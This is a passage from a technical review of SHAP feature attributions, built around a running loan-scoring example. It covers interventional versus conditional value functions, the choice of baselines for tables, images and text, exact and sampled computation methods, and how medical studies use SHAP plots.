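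*The many Shapley values for model explanation* raises more objections to the conditional version. In one example, a linear model trained to predict the progression of diabetes used only three of the ten available features, but conditional SHAP gave credit to the other seven as well. Conditional SHAP can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Take the model f = 100x + y, where the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. Raising y always raises the output, yet y gets about −7.9 for the input (1, 1) and about +16.1 for (1, 0). This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so knowing that y is 0 guarantees that x adds 100 to the output.

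Another objection in the same paper is about how the conditional expectation is estimated. If no other record shares the rejected applicant's exact income, debt or number of missed payments, any one of these values is enough to identify the applicant. The first feature in every order then gets the whole −30, so each feature averages −10, whatever its coefficient. Averaging over applicants with similar values helps, but the diabetes attributions changed with the definition of "similar". This is a problem with estimating by matching exact records, but it doesn't show that the conditional expectation itself is the wrong target.

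Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither version is right in general, and that the choice depends on what one wants to learn. They give an example for each. To illustrate the interventional version, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, an online lending company, to predict who would default. They then ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and moved them to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the other. This was guaranteed, because in a logistic regression a feature's interventional value, measured in log odds, is exactly how much the prediction falls when that feature is moved to its average. The result confirms that the interventional version describes the model's formula, but it is little evidence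 about models that are not linear.

The second application used gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, simulated a drug response that depended on those 40 and trained a sparse linear model to predict it. Such a model tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. It may leave out a gene that affects the response, and interventional SHAP then gives that gene no credit. Conditional SHAP spreads the credit over the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. Credit for features the model doesn't use can therefore help a biologist decide which genes to test next. Training the model with a different penalty was another solution, because it spread the model's weights over correlated genes and interventional SHAP then spread the credit too.

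Conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. In their third example, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using US health survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, but when they included it among the features to receive credit, conditional SHAP gave it a share and the other features' shares shrank. They suggest that this could help reveal when a model relies on a sensitive feature through its correlates, but add that a simple correlation analysis could do the same.

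For someone who has been refused a loan, I would expect the lender's rule to matter more than the correlations in its customer data. 

That favours the interventional version, as long as the model's outputs for off-distribution inputs don't distort the result. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22" because avoiding one version's problem means accepting the other's.

The conditional version also takes more work. Since nobody knows the true distribution of the data, someone has to model it for every coalition, and any errors in that second model end up in the explanation. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, compared many ways of modeling it. Assuming a formula for the distribution, such as the bell curve, worked best when the formula was nearly correct. Otherwise they recommend either a model that generates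 plausible values or a regression similar in form to the model being explained. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates the expectations with large networks pre-trained on tables, and describes the conditional version as standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) also uses the conditional version, but calls the choice of version "not a settled matter".

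### Causal and data-restricted compromises

Some researchers have looked for a value function between the two. Taufiq and colleagues describe a causal version by Heskes and colleagues, which sets the known features by hand and lets the other features change as they would in the real world. If low income leads to debt, setting income to 40 also changes the expected debt, but setting debt doesn't change income. This method requires knowing which features cause which.

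Taufiq and colleagues' own proposal, ManifoldShap, restricts the interventional version to a region Z of realistic inputs:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z].

It draws the absent features independently of the known ones, then discards any combination outside Z. In practice, a separate classifier can learn to recognise realistic inputs. For the two equal bits and the input (1, 1), the versions give x₁ and x₂ these attributions.

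| Version | Model f = x₁ | Model f = x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 |
| Conditional | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| ManifoldShap | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

ManifoldShap gives the same result as conditional SHAP here because discarding the unrealistic pairs leaves only equal bits. The two methods differ more when the features are loosely related. Suppose the bits agree in 90% of cases. If Z includes all four combinations, ManifoldShap gives 1/2 and 0 for f = x₁, while conditional SHAP gives 0.3 and 0.2. If Z leaves out the rarer combinations, ManifoldShap again gives 1/4 and 1/4. Its explanation therefore depends on which data someone counts as realistic.

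No rule can ignore off-distribution inputs, give unused features zero, and still produce attributions that add up to the required total. A rule that ignores off-distribution inputs must explain f = x₁ and f = x₂ identically, because the models differ only on those inputs. If the rule also gives unused features zero, x₂ must get zero for the first model and x₁ must get zero for the second. Both features then get zero for both models, but the attributions have to add up to 1/2.

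Yeh and colleagues multiply the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that unlikely inputs have little effect. Taufiq and colleagues object that this explains the product instead of the model. In their example, the two features are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, and the model is f = exp(x₁²/2). Multiplying by the density cancels x₁ and leaves a function of x₂ alone, so x₁ gets a Shapley value of zero even though it is the only feature the model uses.

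### The background data set the question

After choosing a value function, the analyst still has to choose the background data. Aas and colleagues give the example of a driver's predicted risk of crashing. SHAP usually explains how that risk differs from the average for everyone with a licence, whereas LIME compares it with the average for similar drivers.

The lender could compare the rejected applicant, who scored 15, with several groups or individuals. The reference values below are invented for illustration, except those in the first row.

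| Reference (income, debt, missed payments) | Reference score | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (60, 10, 0.5) | 45 | −10 | −5 | −15 |
| Average approved applicant (70, 5, 0) | 60 | −15 | −10 | −20 |
| One borderline applicant (40, 10, 0) | 40 | 0 | −5 | −20 |
| Average applicant with two missed payments (44, 13, 2) | 19 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

All four rows are correct. Missed payments are the largest factor in the first three rows but contribute zero in the last, because everyone in that comparison has missed two. The last row explains why this applicant scored lower than others with the same payment record. That is a reasonable comparison, but probably not the one to use in a rejection notice.

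*The many Shapley values for model explanation* treats the freedom to choose a baseline as useful. If an applicant wants to know what they could do differently, the lender can choose a baseline that matches the applicant on features they can't change, such as age. Those features then get zero attribution, leaving only the features the applicant can change. The paper concedes that the reader has to keep the baseline in mind, and that sometimes no baseline is clearly better than another. In that case, an alternative is to average over many baselines.

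SHAP's attributions also depend on how the absent values are drawn. They can all come from the same background example, which preserves the relationships among them, or each can be drawn separately. For the two equal bits and the model f = x₁x₂, drawing them together gives a base value of 1/2, and the input (1, 1) gets attributions of 1/4 and 1/4. Drawing them separately includes the impossible inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the average, which lowers the base value to 1/4 and raises the attributions to 3/8 each.

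### Absence in images

A photograph has no natural average to fill in for its hidden parts, so software commonly replaces them with black, grey or a blurred copy, all of which are fixed baselines. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) summarises their weaknesses. Black or grey areas are artificial signals that can affect the output, while blurring removes fine detail but leaves broad shapes and colours visible. A black baseline also cannot give credit to a pixel that is already black, even if the model responds to its darkness, because replacing it changes nothing.

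In a study by Sridhar and colleagues, a network correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. After the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, it classified the brain as healthy, even though the tumour was still visible. Masking also pushed predictions towards "healthy" in general. An attribution method that compares masked scans would wrongly treat some of that shift as evidence from the hidden patches.

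Their remedy, MCal, applies a simple linear correction to the network's outputs, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match the network's predictions on the originals. MCal reduced the skew across scans, medical questions and tables, often by more than retraining the whole network did. However, SHAP then explains the corrected model, whose outputs can differ from those of the network in use. Restoring the usual proportion of tumour predictions also doesn't guarantee that the output is right for each masked scan.

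*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) hides parts of an image without masking the picture. Its classifier divides the image into tokens, or small coded pieces, and scores each class by adding up how probable the tokens are for that class. To hide a token, the method leaves its term out of the sum. This only approximates removing the token, because the other terms were computed with it in place.

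### Absence in text

Words can be deleted, but what remains may be ungrammatical or mean something else. Replacing them can also mislead, as *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) shows with the film review "plot is fun but confusing", which a version of the language model BERT classified as negative. Random replacement words usually gave "plot" a misleading rank, and words chosen to fit the context could do the same. The model gave "plot is fun but brief" a 3% chance of being negative, but it gave "practice is fun but brief" a 51% chance. The substitute "practice" was supposed to stand for missing information, yet it moved the prediction more than the original word did. Lu proposes substitutes that carry no information about the class, so that the model's prediction given the substitute alone equals its average prediction. The example illustrates the problem but is a poor measure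 of it, because it is a single sentence and the ranking Lu treats as correct came from candidates suggested by researchers.

With large language models, many methods omit parts of the prompt. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes one called TokenSHAP, which leaves out different tokens, reruns the model and measures how similar the new answer is to the original. If "sort" is removed from a request for sorting code and the new code no longer sorts anything, that word gets a high attribution. The game's payoff here is similarity to the original answer rather than the probability or score used in the previous examples.

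When a language model classifies rows of a table, deleting only part of a field can leave a false value in the prompt instead of a missing one. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains such models, gives the example of deleting the "5" from "Age: 50", which leaves "Age: 0". TabSHAP therefore removes the whole field, including both name and value.

*llmSHAP* uses the empty string as its base value, because a language model can respond even to an empty prompt. It also points out that a language model, unlike the lender's formula, can give the same coalition a different worth each time, because it usually picks its words partly at random. The Shapley formula adds a coalition's worth in one place and subtracts it in another, so if the two values differ, they don't cancel and the attributions may not add up. Storing and reusing the first answer for each coalition restores the sum, although a fresh run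 can still produce different attributions.

Other recent methods keep every position in the prompt and change the hidden tokens. *DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces each hidden token with the end-of-text token, which amounts to a fixed baseline. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) lets the hidden token be anything in the vocabulary, so that only the information in it is removed. This is closer to averaging over possible values, as the interventional and conditional versions of SHAP do for tabular data.

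*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that ordinary language models, which predict each token from those before it, are not trained on any input that represents missing text. Padding and blank embeddings are unlike the inputs they saw in training. The paper's own model is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens throughout a text, so it is trained to treat a mask as an unknown word. The paper uses this mask as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that follows the output along a path from the baseline to the input. The mask would also suit SHAP, because the model already predicts from the visible words when a text is partly masked.

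## How SHAP values are calculated and how exact they are

The Shapley formula uses the worth of every coalition. Three features form 8 coalitions, 20 features form 1,048,576, and 30 features form more than a billion. For each coalition, interventional SHAP averages the model's output over the background data. With 20 features, 100 background applicants and a model that takes a millisecond per run, one exact explanation would take about 29 hours.

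*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) reviews 24 algorithms that avoid most of this work. Some evaluate a random selection of coalitions, which works for any model. Others are much faster because they use the structure of one type of model, such as a tree or a neural network.

### Sampling over orders

The Shapley value is an average over orders of the features, so a program can estimate it from a random sample of those orders. The rejected applicant in the lender's linear model has an income of 40, a debt of 15 and two missed payments. One round of sampling for this applicant goes as follows.

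1. Draw an order, such as debt, income, missed payments.
2. Draw a background applicant, such as someone with an income of 70, a debt of 5 and no missed payments, who scores 60.
3. Change this person's values to the rejected applicant's, one at a time and in the drawn order, and run the model after each change. The score falls to 50, then to 35, then to 15.
4. Record the differences: −10 for debt, −15 for income and −20 for missed payments.

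Over many rounds, the averages approach the interventional SHAP values of −5, −10 and −15. Because this model is linear, the order does not affect the results, which vary only with the background applicant chosen.

In the game with the three men, all the variation comes from the order in which they arrive. A adds $5 if he arrives before B and $1 if he arrives after B. The two cases are equally likely, so A's contribution averages $3, with a standard deviation of $2. The average over n random orders has a typical error of 2/√n dollars, which is 20 cents for 100 orders and 2 cents for 10,000, so each extra decimal place of accuracy takes 100 times as many orders.

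Following each order with its reverse does much better here. A comes before B in exactly one of the two, so a single pair of orders already gives him (5 + 1)/2 = 3. This method gives the exact answer whenever players affect each other only in pairs. Chen and colleagues call it antithetic sampling and cite evidence that in practice it does nearly as well as the best of several more complicated schemes.

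Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method draws separate orders for each feature. This lets it use more orders for features whose contributions vary a lot, but the attributions may not add up exactly. Going through a whole order at once, as in the four steps above, needs half as many model runs, because the score after one change is the starting point for the next. This also guarantees that the differences in each round add up. If a method's estimates don't add up, the program can split the gap evenly among the features, which brings the estimates as a whole closer to the true values.

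### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee found another route to the same numbers, through a regression. Their method, KernelSHAP, looks for the additive attribution that comes closest to the worth of all the coalitions. With M features, it chooses the φs that minimise

Σ over all S of π(S) × [v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ for i in S]²,

where a coalition of size s has the weight

π(S) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

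and C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size.

With four features, the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 for coalitions of size one, two and three. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. In practice, the program handles these two cases by requiring that φ₀ exactly equal the base value and that the attributions add up exactly to the prediction.

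Unlike LIME, KernelSHAP gives a coalition with only one known feature the same weight as a coalition with only one absent feature. Lundberg and Lee proved that KernelSHAP's weights produce the Shapley values, which LIME's weights generally don't.

The example of the three men can be solved by hand. With three players, every coalition of one or two has the same weight, 1/3. The shares must add up to 5, so B and C together get 5 − φ_A, where φ_A is A's share. A's share therefore affects only two of the errors. The error is 5 − φ_A for A alone and 4 − (5 − φ_A) = φ_A − 1 for B and C together. The sum of their squares is smallest when φ_A is halfway between 5 and 1, which is 3. In the same way, B's share is halfway between 4 and 0, which is 2, and C's share is 0. These shares add up to 5, as required, and they are the Shapley values.

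For a model with many features, KernelSHAP draws a limited number of coalitions at random, favouring those with high weights, and fits the regression to them. The results contain random error, which shrinks as the number of coalitions grows. An optional penalty on the size of the attributions makes the results more stable but also biases them.

Chen and colleagues compared several sampling methods on boosted trees, for which they could calculate exact SHAP values. On data sets with 10 and 79 features, a version of KernelSHAP that pairs each coalition with its complement (all the other features) was the most accurate method for a given number of samples. With 280 features, methods that sample each feature separately did better. Chen and colleagues suspected that these methods benefit from using few samples on features that hardly matter, and tested this by adding 100 useless columns to the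 smallest data set. The extra columns slowed convergence, but had the least effect on methods that adapt the number of samples to each feature.

### Linear models

A linear model doesn't need sampling. Write the model as f(x) = b + Σ wₖxₖ. The interventional worth of a coalition S is then

v(S) = b + Σ wₖxₖ for k in S + Σ wₖE[Xₖ] for k not in S.

When feature j joins the coalition, wⱼxⱼ replaces wⱼE[Xⱼ] and every other term stays the same. The marginal contribution is therefore identical for all coalitions, and so is their average:

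φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]).

This is the calculation behind the lender's first table.

Setting S to the empty coalition gives the base value, φ₀ = b + Σ wₖE[Xₖ] = E[f(X)]. Lundberg and Lee printed φ₀ = b, the model's intercept, instead. This must be a slip, because a diagram in the same paper starts from the average output. The rejected applicant's attributions sum to −30. Adding them to the average score of 45 gives the correct score of 15, whereas adding them to the intercept of 30 would give 0. The intercept equals the base value only if the weighted averages of the features sum to zero, for example when every feature has been centered by subtracting its average.

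The derivation uses the interventional value function. For conditional values, a variant called correlated Linear SHAP assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions). Real data rarely follow this distribution, so the results are usually biased.

### Trees

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced TreeSHAP, which calculates Shapley values for tree models without random sampling. Each input to a tree ends up at one leaf, which holds one number. Only the features on the path to a leaf can affect whether an input ends up there, so a leaf reached after six questions involves at most six features, even if the data have hundreds. Because of the additivity property of Shapley values, TreeSHAP can explain each tree separately and add up the results.

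Suppose the lender fits one small tree to 100 past applicants. The tree first splits them by whether their income is below 50. The 50 applicants with higher incomes all score 60, including the 10 who have missed a payment. The tree then splits the other 50 by whether they have missed a payment. The 20 who haven't score 40, and the 30 who have score 20. The average score is 44. A new applicant with a low income and a missed payment scores 20, so the SHAP values of the two features must add up to −24.

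When a tree splits on a known feature, path-dependent TreeSHAP follows the branch that matches the applicant's value. When the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by the number of training examples that went down each. When only the low income is known, it averages 40 and 20 with weights of 20 and 30, which gives 28. When only the missed payment is known, it weights the two income branches equally and gets (60 + 20)/2 = 40.

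Interventional TreeSHAP instead compares the applicant with one background example at a time. Where both would take the same branch, the program follows it. Where they would take different branches, the program follows both, because coalitions that include the feature take the applicant's branch and the others take the background example's. For instance, compared with a high earner who has never missed a payment, the applicant gets −30 for income and −10 for the missed payment. Each feature's SHAP value is the average of its results over all the background examples.

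With the 100 past applicants as background data, the two variants and the true conditional values come out as follows.

| | Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Interventional TreeSHAP | True conditional values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth with nothing known | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Worth with income known | 28 | 32 | 28 |
| Worth with missed payment known | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Worth with both known | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| SHAP value of income | −18 | −16 | −13 |
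| SHAP value of missed payment | −6 | −8 | −11 |

Lundberg and colleagues describe the path-dependent variant as using conditional expectations, but Chen and colleagues classify it as a biased estimate of the conditional values. In this example, the variant matches the conditional version when only income is known and the interventional version when only the missed payment is known. Of the 40 past applicants with a missed payment, 30 had low incomes, so the conditional version gives the low-income branch a weight of 3/4. The path-dependent variant gives it 1/2 because the tree splits on income first, and the counts at that split include all past applicants, not only those with a missed payment.

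The path-dependent values also depend on the tree's structure. A different tree could split on missed payments first and still give each applicant the same score as before. Path-dependent TreeSHAP would then assign −11 to income and −13 to the missed payment, reversing their ranking. The interventional and conditional values would stay the same, because they depend only on the model's outputs and the data.

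Both variants are fast. The direct method takes a number of steps proportional to T × L × M × 2^M for T trees with up to L leaves and M features. Path-dependent TreeSHAP takes only about T × L × D² steps, where D is the depth of the deepest tree. It sends all the coalitions down the tree together and tracks how many of each size reach each leaf, since a coalition's weight depends on its size. The interventional variant takes about T × L × R steps, where R is the number of background examples (Lundberg and colleagues used 200).

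They also estimated how much processor time sampling would have taken in their study of kidney disease, which had 333 features and 10,745 patient visits. Bringing the random error below 1% of the tenth-largest attribution would have taken almost two days. TreeSHAP has no random error, because the same tree and data always give the same result.

### Neural networks

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each making simple calculations with the results of the previous one. Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee built on the older method DeepLIFT, runs the network on the input and on a baseline and compares the results at every layer. For each simple component, it divides the change in output by the change in input. It then works backwards from the network's output to the features, multiplying these ratios together much like the chain rule in calculus.

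Deep SHAP can differ from the exact Shapley values even for a small network such as f = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 2), with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The sum inside the brackets rises by 3, from −2 to 1, with x₁ contributing 1 and x₂ contributing 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, a third as much as the sum, so Deep SHAP divides each contribution by 3 and assigns 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂. The exact Shapley values are 1/2 each, because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed. Both sets of values add up to 1, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

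The 2017 version of Deep SHAP used the average input as its only baseline. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* argues that this is wrong for non-linear models, whose output for the average input differs from their average output. The revised method calculates attributions for many baselines and averages them. The attributions still add up at every layer, but the other Shapley axioms are not guaranteed. The paper recommends the method mainly for debugging models and finding scientific leads, and suggests exact methods or interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

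Passing contributions backwards can also help explain lending decisions when a bank's model uses a credit score from another company's model. The bank can calculate the credit score's contribution and send it to that company, which divides it among the features its own model uses. Neither has to show the other its model, as long as they agree on the baselines. In a simulation with a bank, a credit-scoring company and a fraud-scoring company, this method was several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP, which would also have needed access to all three models.

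### Stated targets and actual results

Most of the common algorithms compute something other than the conditional values in SHAP's original definition.

| Algorithm | What its designers set out to estimate | What it computes | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling over orders | Interventional values | Interventional values | Yes |
| KernelSHAP | Conditional values | Interventional values | Yes |
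| Linear SHAP | Conditional values, assuming independent features | Exact interventional values | No |
| Correlated Linear SHAP | Conditional values | Conditional values for normally distributed features | Yes |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Conditional values | Values for averages weighted by the tree's branch counts | No |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | Interventional values | Exact interventional values | No |
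| Deep SHAP (2017) | Conditional values, assuming independent features and a linear network | Approximate values for one baseline, the average input | No |
| Deep SHAP (2021) | Interventional values | Approximate interventional values | No |

Wherever the table mentions interventional values, it means the values for the background data that the user supplies.

### Which cases allow an exact answer?

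In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) worked out which SHAP values can be calculated exactly by a fast algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the cases they call hard, a fast algorithm could also be used to solve a large class of other problems quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

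| Model | Baseline and interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, single trees, sums of trees | Fast | Fast for independent features, hard for the distribution of an actual data set |
| Ensembles of trees that vote on a class | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks | Hard | Hard |

For the first group of models, baseline and interventional SHAP remain fast to compute even if the features depend on each other through a hidden Markov model, in which each feature's value depends on a hidden state that changes from one feature to the next.

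These results explain why path-dependent TreeSHAP can only approximate the true conditional values. It runs quickly on every tree, and no algorithm that does so can always compute those values exactly, unless problems widely believed to be hard can be solved quickly.

The lender should also think about which output to explain. If the outputs of its 2,000 trees add up to a score, interventional TreeSHAP can explain that score exactly. Explaining the yes-or-no decision is a hard problem, because the decision depends on whether the sum reaches 40, so the program can no longer use additivity to treat each tree separately.

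### Provable bounds for neural networks

Hardness results concern the worst case, and particular networks can be easier. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriSHAP, an algorithm that calculates a lower and an upper limit for each SHAP value and then narrows the gap between them. It groups coalitions by which features they include or leave out. For each group, it uses neural network verification techniques to find limits on how much a feature can add to any coalition in the group. It multiplies these limits by the group's total Shapley weight, adds up the results and then splits the groups that contribute most to the remaining uncertainty.

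In the example of the three men, A adds between $1 and $5 to any coalition, so his share must lie between $1 and $5. Splitting the coalitions by whether they include B gives two groups with equal weight. A always adds $5 in one group and $1 in the other, so the lower and upper limits on his share are now both $3. The algorithm doesn't need to split the coalitions by whether they include C.

Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They divided an image into 64 patches, which form more than 10^19 coalitions, and computed the exact SHAP values in 34 seconds. This was possible because many of the coalitions had the same worth.

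On tabular data, listing every coalition was faster than VeriSHAP for up to about a million coalitions, but ran out of memory beyond that. VeriSHAP found exact values for up to 2^25 (about 34 million) coalitions, with a median time of 316 seconds for the largest of these problems. For a data set with 60 features, VeriSHAP took 13 seconds to narrow every value to within ±10% of the network's output, but didn't reach ±1% within the time and memory limits. On three data sets with fewer than 60 features, it couldn't reach even ±10%.

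The running time also depends on the type of network. VeriSHAP took 25 seconds on a network built from functions made of straight pieces, like max(0, z) in the Deep SHAP example, and 670 seconds on a similar network built from smooth curves.

A single KernelSHAP run is much quicker, but it gives no indication of its error. To see how much the estimates vary, Boetius and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 100 times on a mushroom data set. The 100 runs took 346 seconds at the largest sample size that fitted in memory, whereas VeriSHAP computed the exact values in 25 seconds.

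### Faster estimates

When a model is slow to run, choosing coalitions carefully can save time. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model that predicts the worth of untried coalitions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then picks the coalition predicted to reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values the most, runs the original model on it and updates the predictions.

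Shapley values depend only on the difference between each coalition's worth and that of its complement. Rundel and colleagues use this to save more time. Their program evaluates each coalition together with its complement and models only the difference. In the three men's game, A alone is worth 5 and the other two together are worth 4. A's share is half of the $5 profit plus half of the difference of 1, or 2.5 + 0.5 = 3.

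They tested the method on 15 explanation problems with 13 to 111 features, patches or words. Averaged over the 14 problems with the full range of budgets, it had the lowest error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 coalitions, and in some cases it matched the next-best method with about half as many coalitions. It also chose coalitions 233 to 1,634 times faster than the group's earlier method, ShaplEIG, at about the same accuracy. On one problem with 101 features, the time fell from 18 hours to less than a minute.

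ShapleyOG takes time to choose which coalitions to evaluate. When evaluating a coalition took 0.01 seconds, a simpler method reached the same accuracy sooner. When it took 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG was more accurate on average for the same total time. ShapleyOG did worse than simpler methods on some problems with 20 or fewer features, and Rundel and colleagues don't know why.

*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for models that multiply one factor per feature, or add up several such products. One example is the Cox model, which medical researchers use to predict survival. The method calculates a feature's average contribution when each of the other features is included with probability t, then averages the result over all values of t from 0 to 1.

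Suppose one feature multiplies the output by 2 when present, another multiplies it by 3, and the output is 1 with neither. The first feature adds 1 when the second is absent and 3 when it is present. If the second is present with probability t, the first adds 1 + 2t on average. Averaging this over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives 2, the first feature's Shapley value. With more features, the formula becomes a longer polynomial in t, but standard numerical integration can still average it exactly by evaluating it at enough points. Fewer points are often sufficient, and Mohammadi and colleagues provide a way to calculate in advance how many will keep the error below a limit the user sets.

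The method was applied to a Cox model for brain tumours with 396,065 features. An exact calculation used 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per patient. With a maximum error of one in a million, 41 to 53 points were enough, and the calculation took 0.36 seconds. This error limit doesn't cover rounding errors or the error from using a small set of background patients, 30 in this experiment, to represent a population.

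### Errors that more computation cannot remove

A small background dataset can cause an error even if a program evaluates every coalition. In the lender's linear model, the attribution of income is 0.5 × (40 − the average income in the background data). If incomes have a standard deviation of 20, the average of 100 random applicants will typically be off by 2, which shifts the attribution by 1 point. Repeating the calculation with the same 100 applicants gives the same wrong answer. With 10,000 applicants, the typical error in the attribution falls to 0.1 points.

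Approximation errors don't shrink in this way. However long Deep SHAP runs on the small network above, it will assign 1/3 and 2/3 instead of the exact values of 1/2 each. More samples also don't correct mistakes in the second model that conditional SHAP relies on. Chen and colleagues point out that those mistakes are hard to measure, since the true conditional expectations are known only in simple cases such as simulated data.

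The choice of value function is a separate matter, because it determines which quantity the program calculates. For the applicant in the small-tree example, the interventional values are −16 and −8, and the conditional values are −13 and −11. All four numbers are exact, so computing for longer won't bring the two sets closer together. The lender can check for random error by rerunning the program with new random draws, and for background error by using a different sample of past applicants, but neither check can determine whether the low income should count for 16 points or 13.

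## What SHAP explanations reveal and whether they help people decide

A SHAP chart usually shows the attributions as bars that lead from the base value to the prediction. For the rejected applicant and the lender's linear model, the chart has four lines.

| Line | Bar | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | | 45 |
| Missed payments = 2 | −15 | 30 |
| Income = 40 | −10 | 20 |
| Debt = 15 | −5 | 15 |

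The chart starts from the average score of 45, so the bars explain why this applicant scored 30 points below average. They don't explain why the applicant fell 25 points short of the 40 needed for a loan. The second line means missing two payments instead of the average 0.5 takes 15 points off the score. The lines for income and debt work the same way, and the last total is the model's actual output.

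This simple reading works because the model is linear. In the small tree from the last section, interventional SHAP gives −16 to a low income and −8 to a missed payment, so the chart runs from 44 to 28 to 20. If the lender knows only that the income is low, the expected score is 32, and the 28 in the chart is not the expected score at any stage. Learning about the income lowers the expected score by 12 if it comes first and by 20 if the missed payment comes first, and the bar shows the average of the two. The bar therefore means that, averaged over the orders in which the features could become known, this applicant's low income lowers the model's expected score by 16 points compared with these 100 past applicants.

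Many charts for yes-or-no predictions measure contributions in log odds, so a bar of 0.5 does not mean 50 percentage points. Some charts also leave out the smaller bars, so the visible ones don't add up to the prediction.

### What many explanations reveal together

Each chart explains a single prediction, but TreeSHAP is fast enough to explain every prediction in a data set. Lundberg and colleagues used it to study models trained on three medical data sets: a US health survey that followed 14,407 people for about twenty years, the kidney disease study mentioned earlier, and records of 147,000 hospital procedures.

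The first model predicts the risk of death. Its summary plot has a row for each feature, and each row has a dot for each person, placed according to that person's SHAP value for the feature. Age matters most, followed by sex. Being a man rather than a woman adds about 0.6 to the logarithm of the risk, which multiplies the risk by about 1.8, as much as being about seven years older. The plot also shows effects that an average would hide. Blood protein has little influence on most predictions, but for a few people a high level greatly raises the predicted risk.

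A dependence plot shows a feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Among the many people in the survey with a systolic blood pressure of 180, that reading's contribution to the log risk ranged from 0.2 to 0.6. Most of the spread came from age, because the model assigns more risk to high blood pressure in younger people.

To separate such joint effects from a feature's own effect, Lundberg and colleagues introduced SHAP interaction values. For features i and j among M features, the interaction value is

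Φᵢⱼ = Σ over all S without i and j of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 2)! / (2 × (M − 1)!)] × [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)].

A feature's main effect is its SHAP value minus its interaction values. In the sickness score, which is 5 for a fever or a cough alone and 2 for both, the second bracket is 2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8. The weight is 1/2, so each symptom gets an interaction value of −4. Since each symptom's SHAP value is 1, its main effect is 1 − (−4) = 5. The ordinary SHAP chart shows only a bar of 1 for each symptom, which hides a main effect of 5 mostly cancelled by an interaction of −4. In the survey model, the same method showed that the difference in predicted risk between men and women is greatest at about age 60.

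These are patterns in a model's predictions, and acting on them may not have the effect they suggest. In the kidney model, predicted risk starts to rise at a systolic blood pressure of about 125. Lundberg and colleagues mention SPRINT, a randomised trial that compared treating patients to below 120 with treating them to below 140. The lower target reduced cardiovascular disease but made no difference to how fast kidney disease progressed, although long-term follow-up of another trial suggested a benefit for the kidneys.

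### A data error in a hospital

Lundberg and colleagues trained the hospital model to predict how long a procedure will take, using one year of records, and ran it on the next three years as if the hospital were using it. They used SHAP to explain the model's error on each procedure rather than its prediction. For example, a model whose only input is the operating room might predict 100 minutes for a background case and 80 minutes for the current one. If the procedure takes 80 minutes, the room reduces the squared error from 400 to 0, so its SHAP value is −400. If the procedure takes 110 minutes, the room increases the squared error from 100 to 900, so its SHAP value is +800. A feature whose SHAP values drift from negative to positive has started to harm the model's accuracy.

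As a test, researchers swapped the labels of rooms 6 and 13 two-thirds of the way through the data. The model's overall error didn't visibly change, because few procedures took place in those rooms, but the plot for room 6 showed a clear shift.

They also found an error that nobody had planted. Early in the simulated deployment, the feature for general anaesthesia suddenly began adding to the model's error. The increase came from procedures with a blank anaesthesia field at one hospital. The researchers checked the hospital's system and found that a temporary configuration fault had broken the link that normally filled in this field from the anaesthetist's notes.

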